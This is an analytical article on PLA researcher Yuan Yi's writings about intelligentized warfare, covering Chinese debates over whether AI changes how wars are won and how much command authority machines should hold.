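# Yuan Yi of the PLA Academy of Military Science on intelligentized warfare

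## Who Yuan Yi is and what he has written

Yuan Yi (袁艺) is a researcher at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the institute for military theory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Yuan writes on emerging technologies and future war, mostly in short newspaper articles and mostly with co-authors. The articles belong to a large Chinese literature on intelligentization (智能化), the military's term for building artificial intelligence into weapons, command and organization. Many contributors expect intelligentization to produce a new kind of war, intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). They disagree about how new it will be and how much of a commander's work machines will do, and Yuan has written on both questions.

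Few of these texts exist in English, and foreign readers mostly know them through summaries. The fullest is by Iida Masafumi of the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), Iida attributes an April 2019 article on command to AMS people. American scholars had already described Yuan as an AMS "researcher" in 2017, but it is unclear whether this translates 研究员, a grade on a par with professor. The byline on an article of 20 June 2019 lists three names without rank or unit.

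Without tone marks, "Yuan Yi" can stand for several Chinese names, and more than one person may write theirs 袁艺. An article therefore counts as Yuan's below only if the AMS affiliation, the subject or a known co-author points to this author as well as the name.

### The known articles

Four articles pass that test. They rest on very different evidence, which the last column gives.

| Date | Article | Outlet | Co-authors | Known from |
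| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January 2017 | "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?" (人工智能将指挥未来战争？) | China Military Online, a PLA news site | None | Citations in American scholarship |
| 18 April 2019 | "Also on 'Autonomous Decision-Making' in Intelligentized Command" | PLA Daily | Gao Dongming, Zhang Yujun | Iida's summary |
| 20 June 2019 | "Get War Design Right by Stressing Its Main Contents" (突出主要内容搞好战争设计) | PLA Daily | Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei | The Chinese text itself |
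| 12 September 2019 | "How to Combine the Development of Mechanization, Informatization and Intelligentization" | PLA Daily | Guo Yonghong, Bai Guangwei | A note in Iida's study |

American scholars cite the 2017 article for describing a new command-support system as an "external brain" for commanders. A team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology, another PLA institution, had built the system. The April 2019 article is about which command decisions people may hand over to AI. Its title begins with "also on" (也谈), a phrase Chinese writers use when joining a discussion others have started. The September article treats mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as processes that support one another.

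The June article is broader than the other three, and AI takes up only a small part of it. In *突出主要内容搞好战争设计*, Wang, Bai and Yuan (2019) set out what they call war design, which means studying future wars to decide what army to build. They divide the job into five parts: planners judge the form of war, predict which wars may come, work out how such wars are won, develop a concept for fighting them, and use all this to determine what forces the country needs. The capabilities that Wang, Bai and Yuan want specified include strategic transport and nuclear deterrence.

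Bai Guangwei is listed as a co-author twice. Another co-author, Gao Dongming, later published an article with Zhou Xiaocheng in PLA Daily, in December 2019, on people and machines fighting together. The list shows what Yuan thought between 2017 and 2019. It ends in September 2019, so it contains nothing on large language models, the text-generating systems that have since come to dominate AI.

### "Yuan Yun" and Yuan Yi

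The English version of Iida's study attributes the April and September 2019 articles to "Yuan Yun". This is almost certainly Yuan Yi, and the different spelling comes from a Japanese character.

Iida's Japanese original, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), writes Chinese names in the character forms that Japanese readers use. Zhang Yujun's name changes from the mainland form 张玉军 to 張玉軍, and the last character of Bai Guangwei's changes from 炜 to 煒. The character 艺 (yi, "art") becomes 芸, so 袁艺 becomes 袁芸. But 芸 is also a separate Chinese character, pronounced *yun*, that names a herb. Whoever prepared the English version evidently read the Japanese form as Chinese. The introduction to that version also wrongly prints the characters for intelligentized warfare after the words "informatized warfare", where the Japanese text has the correct ones.

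Two independent links support the identification. The printed byline of the June 2019 article includes 袁艺 and Bai Guangwei, and Bai also co-wrote the September article. The January 2017 article, by a 袁艺 of the AMS, is on the same subject as the April 2019 article, which Iida attributes to AMS authors. The identification remains an inference because it does not rest on the Chinese bylines of the April and September articles, which would settle it. If it is wrong, a Yuan Yi and a Yuan Yun both wrote with Bai Guangwei on future war for the same newspaper within twelve weeks.

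### The academy, the university and the newspaper

The AMS, which Iida calls the PLA's think-tank, does research for the army's leadership and advises the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its strategy department wrote the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard guide to Chinese military thought. The academy also awards degrees. Yao Yunzhu, a PLA scholar who joined the army in 1970, received a doctorate in military science there in 1998, according to *YAO Yunzhu*, a biography from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

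The National Defense University (NDU) is mainly a school for senior officers, though its teachers also do research. Xiao Tianliang, its president in 2023, was both a lieutenant general and a professor who supervised doctoral students. The *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023) describes a long career teaching and researching military strategy. Xiao also edited the NDU's *Science of Military Strategy* in 2015. Two PLA institutions have therefore published books under that title, so readers need to know which institution's book is being quoted. An AMS affiliation like Yuan's puts an author close to the people who advise the high command, but it does not make that author the final authority on theory, and NDU professors write on intelligentized warfare just as freely.

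PLA Daily (解放军报), where three of the four articles appeared, is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Its Military Forum page (军事论坛) carries signed articles on theory. The page of 20 June 2019 names the responsible editor, Hou Yongbo, gives an email address for the forum, and has a column headed "contending views" (观点争鸣). An editor at the army's own newspaper has approved each article there, so its contents are at least permissible, but they do not bind anyone. Units must follow the army's combat regulations, which the PLA was rewriting at the time, as another contributor remarked on the same page as Yuan's article.

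Hu Jian, who had worked on exercises for years, was unimpressed by much of the new theory. In a piece printed alongside the article by Wang Ke and colleagues, he complained that the army had adopted foreign ideas uncritically and produced some academic "garbage" (垃圾). He gave the example of exercises between combined-arms brigades in which the attackers could not break a tight mobile defence. The defenders told Hu that they would win even if they lost their command post, because their units from battalion level down could coordinate by themselves. Hu concluded that a theory which holds for a whole war or a large operation may fail in a single engagement.

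Eleven months later the same forum published a warning about military AI. The article (PLA Daily, 2020) describes an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to fall behind, so all of them press on with systems they know to be unreliable. It also discusses poisoned data, the possible disappearance of human supervision, and the temptation to strike first when decisions take almost no time. An editor who publishes both this and enthusiasts' articles is not enforcing a single line. The range of views is still limited, since none of the articles Iida surveyed, most of them from PLA Daily and similar outlets, argued that AI would matter little to war.

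Foreign analysts rely heavily on material of this sort. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), for instance, draws on 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. Such articles are reasonable evidence of what Chinese military writers are discussing, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has decided.

### What the terms mean

Wang, Bai and Yuan start from the form of war (战争形态), which they define as the shape war takes in a historical period, marked mainly by the technical characteristics of its main weapons. They count four forms so far: war with cold weapons such as swords and spears, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war.

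In informatized warfare (信息化战争), networks, sensors and precision weapons make information the decisive resource. The AMS's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, in Iida's summary, explains the concept through three ingredients of war: matter, energy and information. Mechanized armies win by using matter and energy to destroy people and things. In informatized war, better information lets the services fight together efficiently, and a cyberattack can paralyse the enemy's chain of command without physical destruction.

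Intelligentized warfare has no single agreed definition. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the NDU, in Iida's translation, call it war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, also of the NDU, defines it more strictly, requiring networked information systems, intelligentized weapons, matching methods of fighting, and combat that extends to the "cognitive domain", meaning the minds of the enemy's soldiers and leaders. Some writers do not treat it as a separate form of warfare. In Elsa Kania's 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, intelligentization is the last stage of informatization, after digitization and networking.

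The June 2019 article offers a way to decide such cases. Wang Ke and colleagues hold that forms of war differ in three respects:

- the technology of the equipment;
- the organization of the forces;
- the way the forces fight.

A new form of war exists once equipment, organization and ways of fighting have all changed in kind, one after another. Change in equipment is "fundamental and decisive" and is the main marker. Changes in organization and fighting follow from it and are secondary markers. By this test, an army that buys thousands of drones but keeps its old units and tactics has not entered a new form of war.

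The test is usable, but applying it takes judgement because the authors give no threshold for a change "in kind" (质变), a term from Marxist dialectics for the point at which gradual change turns into something new. The test also does not require the old forms to disappear, since the authors observe that current wars mix several generations at once. In 2019 they cautiously concluded that war as a whole was moving towards the advanced stage of informatized warfare, with intelligentized features becoming more and more evident, but they did not add a fifth form to their list.

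The article also defines the winning mechanism (制胜机理), a favourite term in this literature, as the necessary process by which the various factors in a war produce victory. The concept combines the laws of war, which cover war's causes, nature and development, with the laws of war guidance, which cover how a commander should act. The claim that AI changes the winning mechanism is therefore stronger than the claim that AI makes an army better at what it already does, because it implies that victory now comes about in a different way.

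### When the idea became official

In its 2015 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as evolving towards informatization and told the army to prepare for "informatized local wars". AI entered official language after that, in two steps.

The first came in October 2017, in the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress. Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, quotes the report's call to speed up "military intelligentization" (军事智能化). The term refers to a process of equipping and reorganizing the army, not a form of war. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, writes in *New Tech, New Concepts*, an essay on China's plans, that the Chinese government first mentioned intelligentized warfare in 2019. That date fits the record for the form of war and doesn't conflict with the 2017 call for military intelligentization. The call is easy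 to miss if one reads only the report's dated targets, which don't mention AI. Iida lists them as basic mechanization and major progress in informatization by 2020, a basically modernized military by 2035 and a world-class one by mid-century.

The second step was the white paper of 24 July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. The government wrote that war was still evolving towards informatized warfare, but that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Japanese scholars translate the phrase a little more strongly, to mean that its first beginnings are visible. A commentary published by NIDS that September singled out this new view of war as deserving special mention. Yuan and his two co-authors had published much the same judgement five weeks before the white paper. This does not prove that they influenced it, since officials and AMS researchers may have been drawing on the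 same discussions.

In his report to the 20th Congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping named informatized and intelligentized warfare together and told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of both. But the PLA's basic strategic guideline is still to win informatized wars, according to *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute. Chai and Hsieh think the PLA may change the guideline to winning intelligentized wars as China's AI improves.

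## Whether artificial intelligence changes how wars are won

Li Minghai of the NDU published two articles in 2019 on the winning mechanism of intelligentized warfare, one of them titled "Where the Winning Mechanism of Intelligentized Warfare Has Changed". Yuan uses the same vocabulary, but none of his known articles argues that the winning mechanism has changed. They deal more with how mechanization, informatization and intelligentization fit together, so readers have to infer his view of how wars are won.

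### Yuan on the three processes

Besides the four articles already listed, Yuan co-wrote two that PLA Daily published in December 2020. One, with Xu Jinhua and Li Zhifei, appeared on 1 December, and the other, with Zhu Feng and Zhang Yujun, appeared a week later. Zhang had also co-written the April 2019 article on command.

This account of the September 2019 article comes second-hand from *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究*, a 2022 paper by three Taiwanese officers, Chuang Kuo-ping, Chen Chin-ping and Hsu Ming-ching. The paper gives the article's first author as 袁藝, the traditional form of 袁艺, so Iida's "Yuan Yun" is almost certainly Yuan Yi. According to the paper, Yuan, Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei held that mechanization and informatization mainly strengthen people's muscles and senses, while intelligentization strengthens their thinking and then strengthens their muscles and senses further. This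 is the closest Yuan comes to describing a mechanism, and it concerns what AI adds to an army.

Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of a newsletter on China, translates parts of the PLA Daily article of 1 December, which explains why AI is needed. The newsletter does not name the article's authors, so the attribution to Yuan is inferred from the matching date and subject. The authors thought machines had become so complex that people struggled to design and control them, while networks produced more data, true and false mixed together, than anyone could use. They thought AI might solve these problems, but that more mechanization and informatization would not easily do so. They expected AI to take unmanned aircraft, boats and vehicles in stages from direct human control to full autonomy, and finally to self-adaptation.

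In their article of 8 December, *把准机械化信息化智能化融合发展的基本原则*, which is available in the original Chinese, Yuan, Zhu and Zhang (2020) expect mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to continue side by side for a long time. The three processes can help one another. For example, American deep-learning software sorts more intelligence than human analysts could handle. The processes can also compete for money, and the authors warn that their combined benefit is then less than the sum of their separate benefits (1+1+1 < 3).

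The three authors reject what they call technology-only thinking (唯技术论), citing Cold War history. In 1979 Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, predicted a "military-technical revolution". By the authors' account, the Pentagon took up the idea in the early 1990s, concluded that technology alone does not make a revolution, and renamed it the "revolution in military affairs". Yuan and his co-authors agree that new weapons bring a leap in capability only when tactics, theory and organization change with them.

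Yuan, Zhu and Zhang also argue that mechanization still matters, although China's defence ministry had announced twelve days earlier that the PLA had basically completed it. They warn that weak mechanization, in aircraft engines for example, would hold back everything else, and that AI cannot break through without the computing power and data that informatization supplies. Their most dramatic passage is about small nuclear fusion reactors rather than AI. They think these reactors would fill the battlefield with high-energy weapons and start a contest over interplanetary space.

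Together, these articles cover most of the changes one would expect from AI: better judgement, unmanned forces, adaptation and speed, the last of which Iida reports from the April 2019 article. They don't explain why a side with these advantages would win in a different way rather than win more easily in the old way.

### Does dependence rule out a break?

Iida cites the September 2019 article in a note on how the three processes complement one another, attached to his account of two writers who stress continuity. Yuan may still see a break between informatized and intelligentized war, although the citation could suggest otherwise, because dependence between the processes doesn't settle the matter. Informatized armies still need engines and armour, yet Wang, Bai and Yuan count informatized war as a form of its own.

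Yuan, Zhu and Zhang even write that the three processes differ fundamentally in how they generate combat power (战斗力生成机理). The Chinese phrase resembles the one for "winning mechanism", but it refers to how an army acquires combat power, while a winning mechanism is how that power produces victory. An army could change how it acquires combat power without changing how it wins.

A strong claim that AI changes the rules is harder to reconcile with a long coexistence of old and new forms of war. In the translated article of 1 December, the authors describe pickup trucks and stealth aircraft in the same Syrian war, and mechanized, informatized and elementary intelligentized fighting all at once. If that mix lasts for decades, so do the older ways of winning. All of this best fits the reading that Yuan thought a new form of war had begun to appear by 2020, still depended on the old ones, and would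 mature only once organization and tactics had caught up with the equipment.

### Break or continuation

According to Iida's summary, Li Minghai argues that how people produce things in a given age determines how they fight. Handcraft in farming societies led to war with swords and spears, industry led to mechanized war, and the information industry led to informatized war. In Li's view, intelligentized war must follow once AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the dominant means of production.

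The summary implies, but does not state, that armies have plenty of whatever their economy makes in bulk. Including this step strengthens the argument. If AI makes judgement cheap and plentiful, trained human attention, which has limited every army so far, will no longer be the limit.

However, Li awkwardly puts firearms in the industrial era with tanks and aircraft, even though armies fought with guns for centuries while most people still farmed. Wang, Bai and Yuan treat firearms warfare as a separate form of war. Li Shijiang's group at the NDU, who also expect a revolution, avoid the problem by tying each change to a particular invention, such as gunpowder or the steam engine.

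Speed is the most readily cited evidence that artificial intelligence changes how wars are won. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that armies needed about three days to observe, orient, decide and act in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours over Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost at once. The contributor inferred deep changes in the winning mechanism. But on these figures the cycle had already shrunk by a factor of more than 400 by 2003, in wars that Chinese writers treat as informatized. The figures therefore support the case for continuity at least as well as the case for a break.

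That camp is not uniform. Wang Li, of the state electronics group CETC, wrote in 2017 that military intelligentization inherits and develops informatization, and that AI gets the most out of weapons armies already have. Yet Wang also called AI "disruptive" and expected the first power to achieve a breakthrough to set the rules of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare", but add that it has "sublated" informatized war, a Marxist term for overcoming something while preserving it. They see the new advantage in combining human and machine intelligence, whereas earlier stages depended on circuits and networks.

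Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), argue more clearly for continuity in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They examine AI's effects on an informatized force at three levels. Individual units become more capable, and unmanned ones become cheaper. Forces can fight as decentralized networks that change shape and survive losses. The decision cycle speeds up. Jia and Wang conclude that war is moving towards "informatized war based on intelligent units", which they expect to strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers but not affect nuclear stability.

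Jia and Wang's three levels nearly match the equipment, organization and ways of fighting in the test that Yuan co-signed. They find change at every level but still classify the result as informatized war. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much war has to change before it counts as a new kind of war. Jia and Wang were also judging the AI of 2020, which they described as a tool for processing data by explicit rules.

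Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering thinks the answer depends on how far AI develops. He reasons that AI is a kind of information technology, so intelligentized war is bound to be informatized war at a higher level, but it could still transform war as deeply as nuclear weapons did if AI develops far enough. Wang Huaimin (2024), a computer scientist at the National University of Defense Technology, gives a historical version of the compromise in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*. Wang argues that the mechanized age produced the computer, which then broke through the limits of mechanization, and that AI, a product of the information age, will do the same to informatization. On this view continuity and disruption alternate, and the translated passage about bottlenecks from December 2020 fits it well.

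### Is there an academy line?

Only Yuan, his co-authors on the April 2019 article and Wu Zhizhong have a clear AMS affiliation among the writers in this dispute. According to Chuang and colleagues, Wu, who works at the academy's centre for political work, wrote in November 2020 that machines amplify human skill, information technology extends perception and AI expands intelligence. Yuan and his co-authors had written something very similar fourteen months earlier.

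The match deserves little weight. In July 2020 Xi Jinping called for the three processes to develop together, and by November the party had included this in its proposals for the next five-year plan. Every military writer then had a reason to stress integration. Yuan's September 2019 article came ten months before Xi's call, so he wasn't repeating it, but the idea was in circulation, and another contributor published on the same theme in PLA Daily that October.

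The NDU appears closer to having a shared view, since both Li Minghai and Li Shijiang's group expect a revolution, but the evidence is only a handful of articles.

### Artificial general intelligence

Two more NDU writers, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, took up the question in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (January 2025). The article discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Hu, a professor who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. An English translation of the article, made with AI assistance, is available.

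Rong and Hu dispute the sceptics' view that large language models are "enabling" technology, which improves existing weapons but cannot bring a true military revolution. They argue that AGI also speeds up science, so an army with AGI would get better weapons of every kind sooner. They admit that the importance of cyberwarfare now looks somewhat exaggerated, which gives the sceptics a precedent. Rong and Hu expect fast autonomous swarms to favour attack so heavily that striking first becomes the best defence, which makes war more likely.

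This argument differs from Li Minghai's and is stronger in one respect, because it does not depend on a theory of economic history. But the continuity camp could reply that better engines and explosives designed by AGI would still be engines and explosives. Rong and Hu conclude that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did, though they hold that war will still be a way of forcing an enemy to submit.

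The translator sees no follow-up to the article and describes the PLA's writing in 2025 and 2026 as turning to practical matters, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sun Bolin (2026), in *强军利器的人工智能技术*, presents AI as a pillar of military strength, which either camp could accept. The theoretical question also remains officially open. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, new PLA regulations require research into the winning mechanisms of both informatized and intelligentized war.

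### A worked example

The main question is whether AI only speeds up existing ways of winning or creates new ones. Drones are a useful case to examine, and these writers repeatedly cite the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Another contributor to PLA Daily (2021) described how Azerbaijan sent reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones against Armenian air defences and troops, and how Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

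Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an attacker sends 200 drones costing $20,000 each against an air base. The defender has a jammer and 40 missiles costing $1 million each, and each missile has a 90% chance of destroying a drone. If people fly the drones by radio, jamming stops 80% of them. If AI on board steers them and finds targets, jamming stops only 10%. In a third case, the defender also has AI-guided interceptor drones costing $10,000 each, enough to send one against every drone that gets past the missiles, and 80% of them hit.

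| Case | Drones left after jamming | Destroyed by missiles | Destroyed by interceptor drones | Get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote pilots | 40 | 36 | none | 4 |
| AI on the attacking drones | 180 | 36 | none | 144 |
| AI on both sides | 180 | 36 | 115 | 29 |

Jia and Wang would recognize the attacker's drones as the cheaper, more capable units they describe. The attacker wins through attrition, by exhausting the defender's missiles, and through a contest over information, by beating the jammer. Li Minghai could reply that the attacker no longer needs a trained pilot for each weapon, so factories and software now determine the size of the force. Li Dapeng would say the outcome depends on whether AI really cuts losses from jamming to 10%. Rong and Hu would probably look beyond the third row and ask how soon the attacker's AI could design a drone that evades the interceptors.

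By the test that Yuan co-signed, the table shows a change in equipment only, which is not enough for a new form of war.

The attacker could also get 144 drones through without AI by launching 900 remotely piloted ones for $18 million. In this engagement, AI therefore saves the attacker 700 drones and 900 pilots, which is a large saving but not a new way of winning. To show a new winning mechanism, Li Minghai's side needs a case in which no number of extra drones, pilots or sensors would achieve the same result. Rong and Hu suggest one when they write that the weaker side may get no opportunity to act, since extra weapons are useless to an army that is always too late to use them. Nagorno-Karabakh was not such a case, because Armenian forces fought on for six weeks despite being badly outmatched in drones.

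## How much command authority machines should have

The fear of always acting too late also drives Yuan's thinking about command. In the PLA Daily article of 18 April 2019, Yuan, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun sort command decisions into three levels and propose a different role for AI at each. Everything below about the article's contents comes from Iida's one-paragraph summary, in English or the Japanese original, not from the Chinese text.

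### The three levels

| Level | Decisions that Iida mentions | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, especially in air, missile and network defence | AI, with three exceptions |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, who hand part of the work to AI |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end a war, control of weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with AI assisting |

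At the tactical level, Yuan and his co-authors think that authority over targets and fire is already passing to AI at a growing pace, because machines react much faster than people. In air defence, missile defence and network defence, they want AI systems to hold command authority in future so that slow human reactions do not cause failures. But they want people to command directly when an operation is politically sensitive, has a special objective, or takes place in a complex environment.

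The three authors expect a partial handover of command authority to machines in campaigns, which would save labour and time. Target selection appears at both the campaign and tactical levels. Presumably a campaign staff decides which kinds of target to attack and in what order, while a tactical system decides which incoming object to shoot at, but the summary doesn't include this distinction.

Machines get tactical authority because they perform better, but people keep the final decision at the strategic level no matter how much AI improves. Iida reports no reason for the difference. The list of strategic decisions includes personnel decisions, which suggests a possible reason, since appointing a general is neither urgent nor a matter of mass death. The authors may care as much about who holds power over the army as about the quality of the decisions.

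### A missile at 30 kilometres

Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 30 km away, roughly where it comes over the horizon. At 900 metres a second, the missile will hit in about 33 seconds. If the radar operator has to ask a superior for permission to fire, and getting an answer takes a minute, the missile will hit first. A machine that decides in two seconds can fire while the missile is still 28 km away.

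The ship can't use all 33 seconds, either. If its interceptor is as fast as the missile and has to destroy it at least 3 km out, the ship must fire while the missile is still 6 km away. That leaves 27 seconds to decide. A contributor to PLA Daily argued more generally in 2021 that decisions based only on a commander's experience are "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓) on a fast-changing battlefield.

In this illustrative case, the approval chain is too slow, but the machine would not necessarily have to act alone. An operator at the console could have ten seconds to stop the launch. If the operator does nothing, the interceptor launches when the missile is 21 km away and meets it about 10 km from the ship. Better sensors would also help. An aircraft that detected the missile at 60 km would give the ship a minute before the last useful launch, just enough for the original approval chain.

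The case for machine authority is strongest in defence against a missile salvo. If twenty missiles arrive together and an operator has ten seconds for all of them, that leaves half a second for each, which is too little for real judgement.

### Who applies the exceptions?

Suppose the two countries are at peace and the object on the radar could be a test missile that has strayed off course. A person should command because the case is politically sensitive, but someone or something must first recognize that it is. If the machine does this, it makes the political judgement that Yuan and his co-authors want to keep for people. If an officer does it, this takes up the seconds that the machine was supposed to save.

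Commanders could settle the matter beforehand by allowing automatic fire in open war and requiring an operator's consent near a disputed island. A contributor to PLA Daily offered a justification for this kind of arrangement in July 2019, writing that intelligent weapons do not reduce the human role, because people have transferred some of their own functions into the weapon. On that view, the commander still decides, but does so earlier. This is probably the most workable reading of Yuan's scheme, though nothing in Iida's summary confirms it. Its weakness is that commanders have to set the rules before they know the facts, and a routine patrol can become part of a crisis within hours.

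The exception for complex environments is harder to defend. In the PLA Daily warning of 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei point out that war is already complex and fast-changing, and that AI systems deployed by several parties make it more so. The systems can clash, which makes accidents more likely. Kania (2025) reports in *Command Confrontation*, a paper on Chinese command systems, that PLA specialists in command and wargaming also accept that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game. If most battlefields count as complex, the exception leaves little of the rule. If only some do, commanders need a threshold for deciding which ones, and the summary doesn't give one.

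Sorting decisions by level is also a problem, because a tactical act can have strategic effects. Yuan and his co-authors say only people should decide when to start a war. But an air-defence system that shoots down a foreign aircraft during a standoff may start one, whatever the leaders intended.

Network defence, which is on their list of jobs for machines, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a defensive system disables the computers an attack is coming from, and the enemy also uses them to watch for nuclear missiles. The enemy then loses part of its warning system and cannot know that the defender didn't intend this.

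Xu and Yang worry about such cases. They observe that when algorithms control software and unmanned craft, the lines between attack and defence and between scouting and striking blur, so an opponent may mistake their use for a direct attack. They also imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war begins, AI identifies targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans rapid strikes against them. A commander who expects this has a reason to strike first. They think human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, so they don't assume that a barrier between the levels will hold.

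Jia and Wang, the civilian scholars who expect nuclear stability to survive, place the structural changes that AI brings at the tactical and campaign levels. Their conclusion depends on those levels staying separate from the nuclear one. A machine would already breach that separation if it put missile silos on a target list.

In Iida's summary, only the exception for political sensitivity addresses these cases. It covers the aircraft in the standoff, since any officer could see in advance that such a case was sensitive, but not the computers, because nobody on the defending side knows what else they do.

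### More machine or more commander

Li Minghai of the NDU would give machines more command authority than Yuan would. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) describes Li as a senior colonel who was then deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response. In January 2019, three months before Yuan's article, Li set out three kinds of "intelligentized decision", which Iida summarizes.

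- In human-machine decisions, people contribute creativity, flexibility and initiative, while machines contribute speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. People make the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, and machines process the data.
- In "cloud brain" decisions, a network links scattered units and serves as their centre for both intelligence and command. After a cyberattack it can quickly rearrange itself and carry on.
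- In neural-network decisions, AI makes strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Li says the third kind depends on further progress in neural networks, so it is a forecast, not a proposal for the army of 2019. The English version of Iida's study makes it sound stranger by describing AI that can "deepen self-awareness". The Japanese term is 自己深化, "self-deepening", which suggests a system that improves itself and implies nothing about consciousness.

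Li and Yuan could therefore agree about nearly every decision an army makes today. They disagree about what should happen if AI becomes better than people at strategy. Li's reason for keeping people in charge of high-level decisions is that they are more creative and flexible than machines, and that reason disappears once machines match them. Yuan and his co-authors rule out handing those decisions to machines even then. They would need to defend that position with an argument about responsibility or political control, because an argument about human ability would fail once machines were better.

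In January 2020, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen wrote that the command systems of informatized warfare are external tools of the brain, which collect and process information for a commander. In intelligentized warfare they expect a "command brain" (指挥大脑), a system so closely joined to the human brain that it becomes an extension of it. AI would take part in every stage of command, and people and machines would normally make decisions together. If they merge in this way, Yuan's question of how much authority machines should have becomes difficult to ask, since there is no point at which one hands authority to the other.

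These three should not be counted as enthusiasts for machine command. A week earlier, Xu and Yang had published a companion piece with Fu Wanjuan on what does not change in intelligentized warfare, and Iida lists it among the articles that stress the human role.

Hu Jianwen, presumably the same author, also wrote about wargames with Wang Keqiang on the page that carried the May 2020 warning. They want computers to handle routine matters such as movement and energy consumption, and people to handle command decisions and damage. They complain that wargames have become less useful as they have been computerised, and that the most famous successes, such as the rehearsals for Pearl Harbor, came before computers. So even Hu, who helped propose the "command brain", wanted a fairly sharp division of labour between people and computers in wargames, which armies already use.

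Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces gives people the largest role. Writing in PLA Daily twelve days after Yuan, Wang called people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" and placed them at the core of the decision cycle. Wang argued that big data, deep learning and smart chips are products of human intelligence, and that machines cannot surpass human creativity, thought or ability to improvise.

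Wang's defence of the commander is less secure than Yuan's because it depends on what machines cannot do. Each advance in AI weakens it, while Yuan's strategic rule is meant to survive any advance. A person who takes part in every decision cycle, as Wang's position requires, may also be too slow to stop the missile. Wang could answer that the people who designed the missile defence are already part of the cycle. But then Wang's position would hardly differ from Yuan's tactical rule, and both writers would have to explain how a designer can foresee a political crisis.

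In a February 2019 article in China National Defense Daily, Dong Jianmin proposes a role for machines that is closer to ordinary staff work. Dong thinks an army can no longer run everything down a vertical chain from the high command to the smallest unit, because no human brain can keep up with the information. Dong's solution is a system that analyses the latest situation and prompts the commander to decide. This would speed up the approval chain in the missile example without removing it, which may be enough for a campaign but not for a defence with only 27 seconds to act.

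### The systems and the official language

Most systems that Chinese institutions have shown publicly fall in the middle of Yuan's scheme, where AI helps with planning and allocation. Kania describes War Skull (战颅), a decision-support system from the National University of Defense Technology. Its developers tested it in wargames, and the PLA has reportedly begun to move it towards operational use. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, an institute of the state electronics group CETC displayed a joint command system that combines reconnaissance from several sources and assists commanders. A start-up called Starsee advertises software that matches weapons to targets. Kania cautions that the public evidence does not show how far the work has progressed, and thinks more is almost certainly going on than companies display.

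Chang Chih-wei, writing in the Taiwanese navy's journal, thinks War Skull and a second system called Prophet (先知) can drastically shorten the decision cycle and fill in enough of the battlefield picture to find forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. As a defence, Chang recommends feeding such systems polluted data and decoys. If that works, it is a problem for Yuan's tactical rule, because an enemy who can deceive a machine with authority to fire can also choose when it fires.

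Language models have entered the field since Yuan's known articles. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for command and control. One sample question is what steps a commander normally takes to reach a decision. The answer starts with analysing the other side and judging the situation, followed by drawing up a plan. An instructor could give the same answer, and a model that gives it leaves the decision with the commander.

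At least one Chinese experiment has given a machine the command authority that Yuan withholds, though only in simulations. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that a "virtual commander" at the NDU's Joint Operations College has supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. Its makers modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. They keep it in the laboratory, and Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

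Leaving people in charge achieves little if they can't judge a machine's recommendations. Kania reports that from 2015 Chinese leaders complained of "five incapables" (五个不会) among their officers, meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Kania adds that training has since improved matters. Still, an officer with those failings would probably approve whatever plan the computer produced. At the campaign level, where Yuan wants only a partial handover, the machine could end up making the whole decision without any change in the rules.

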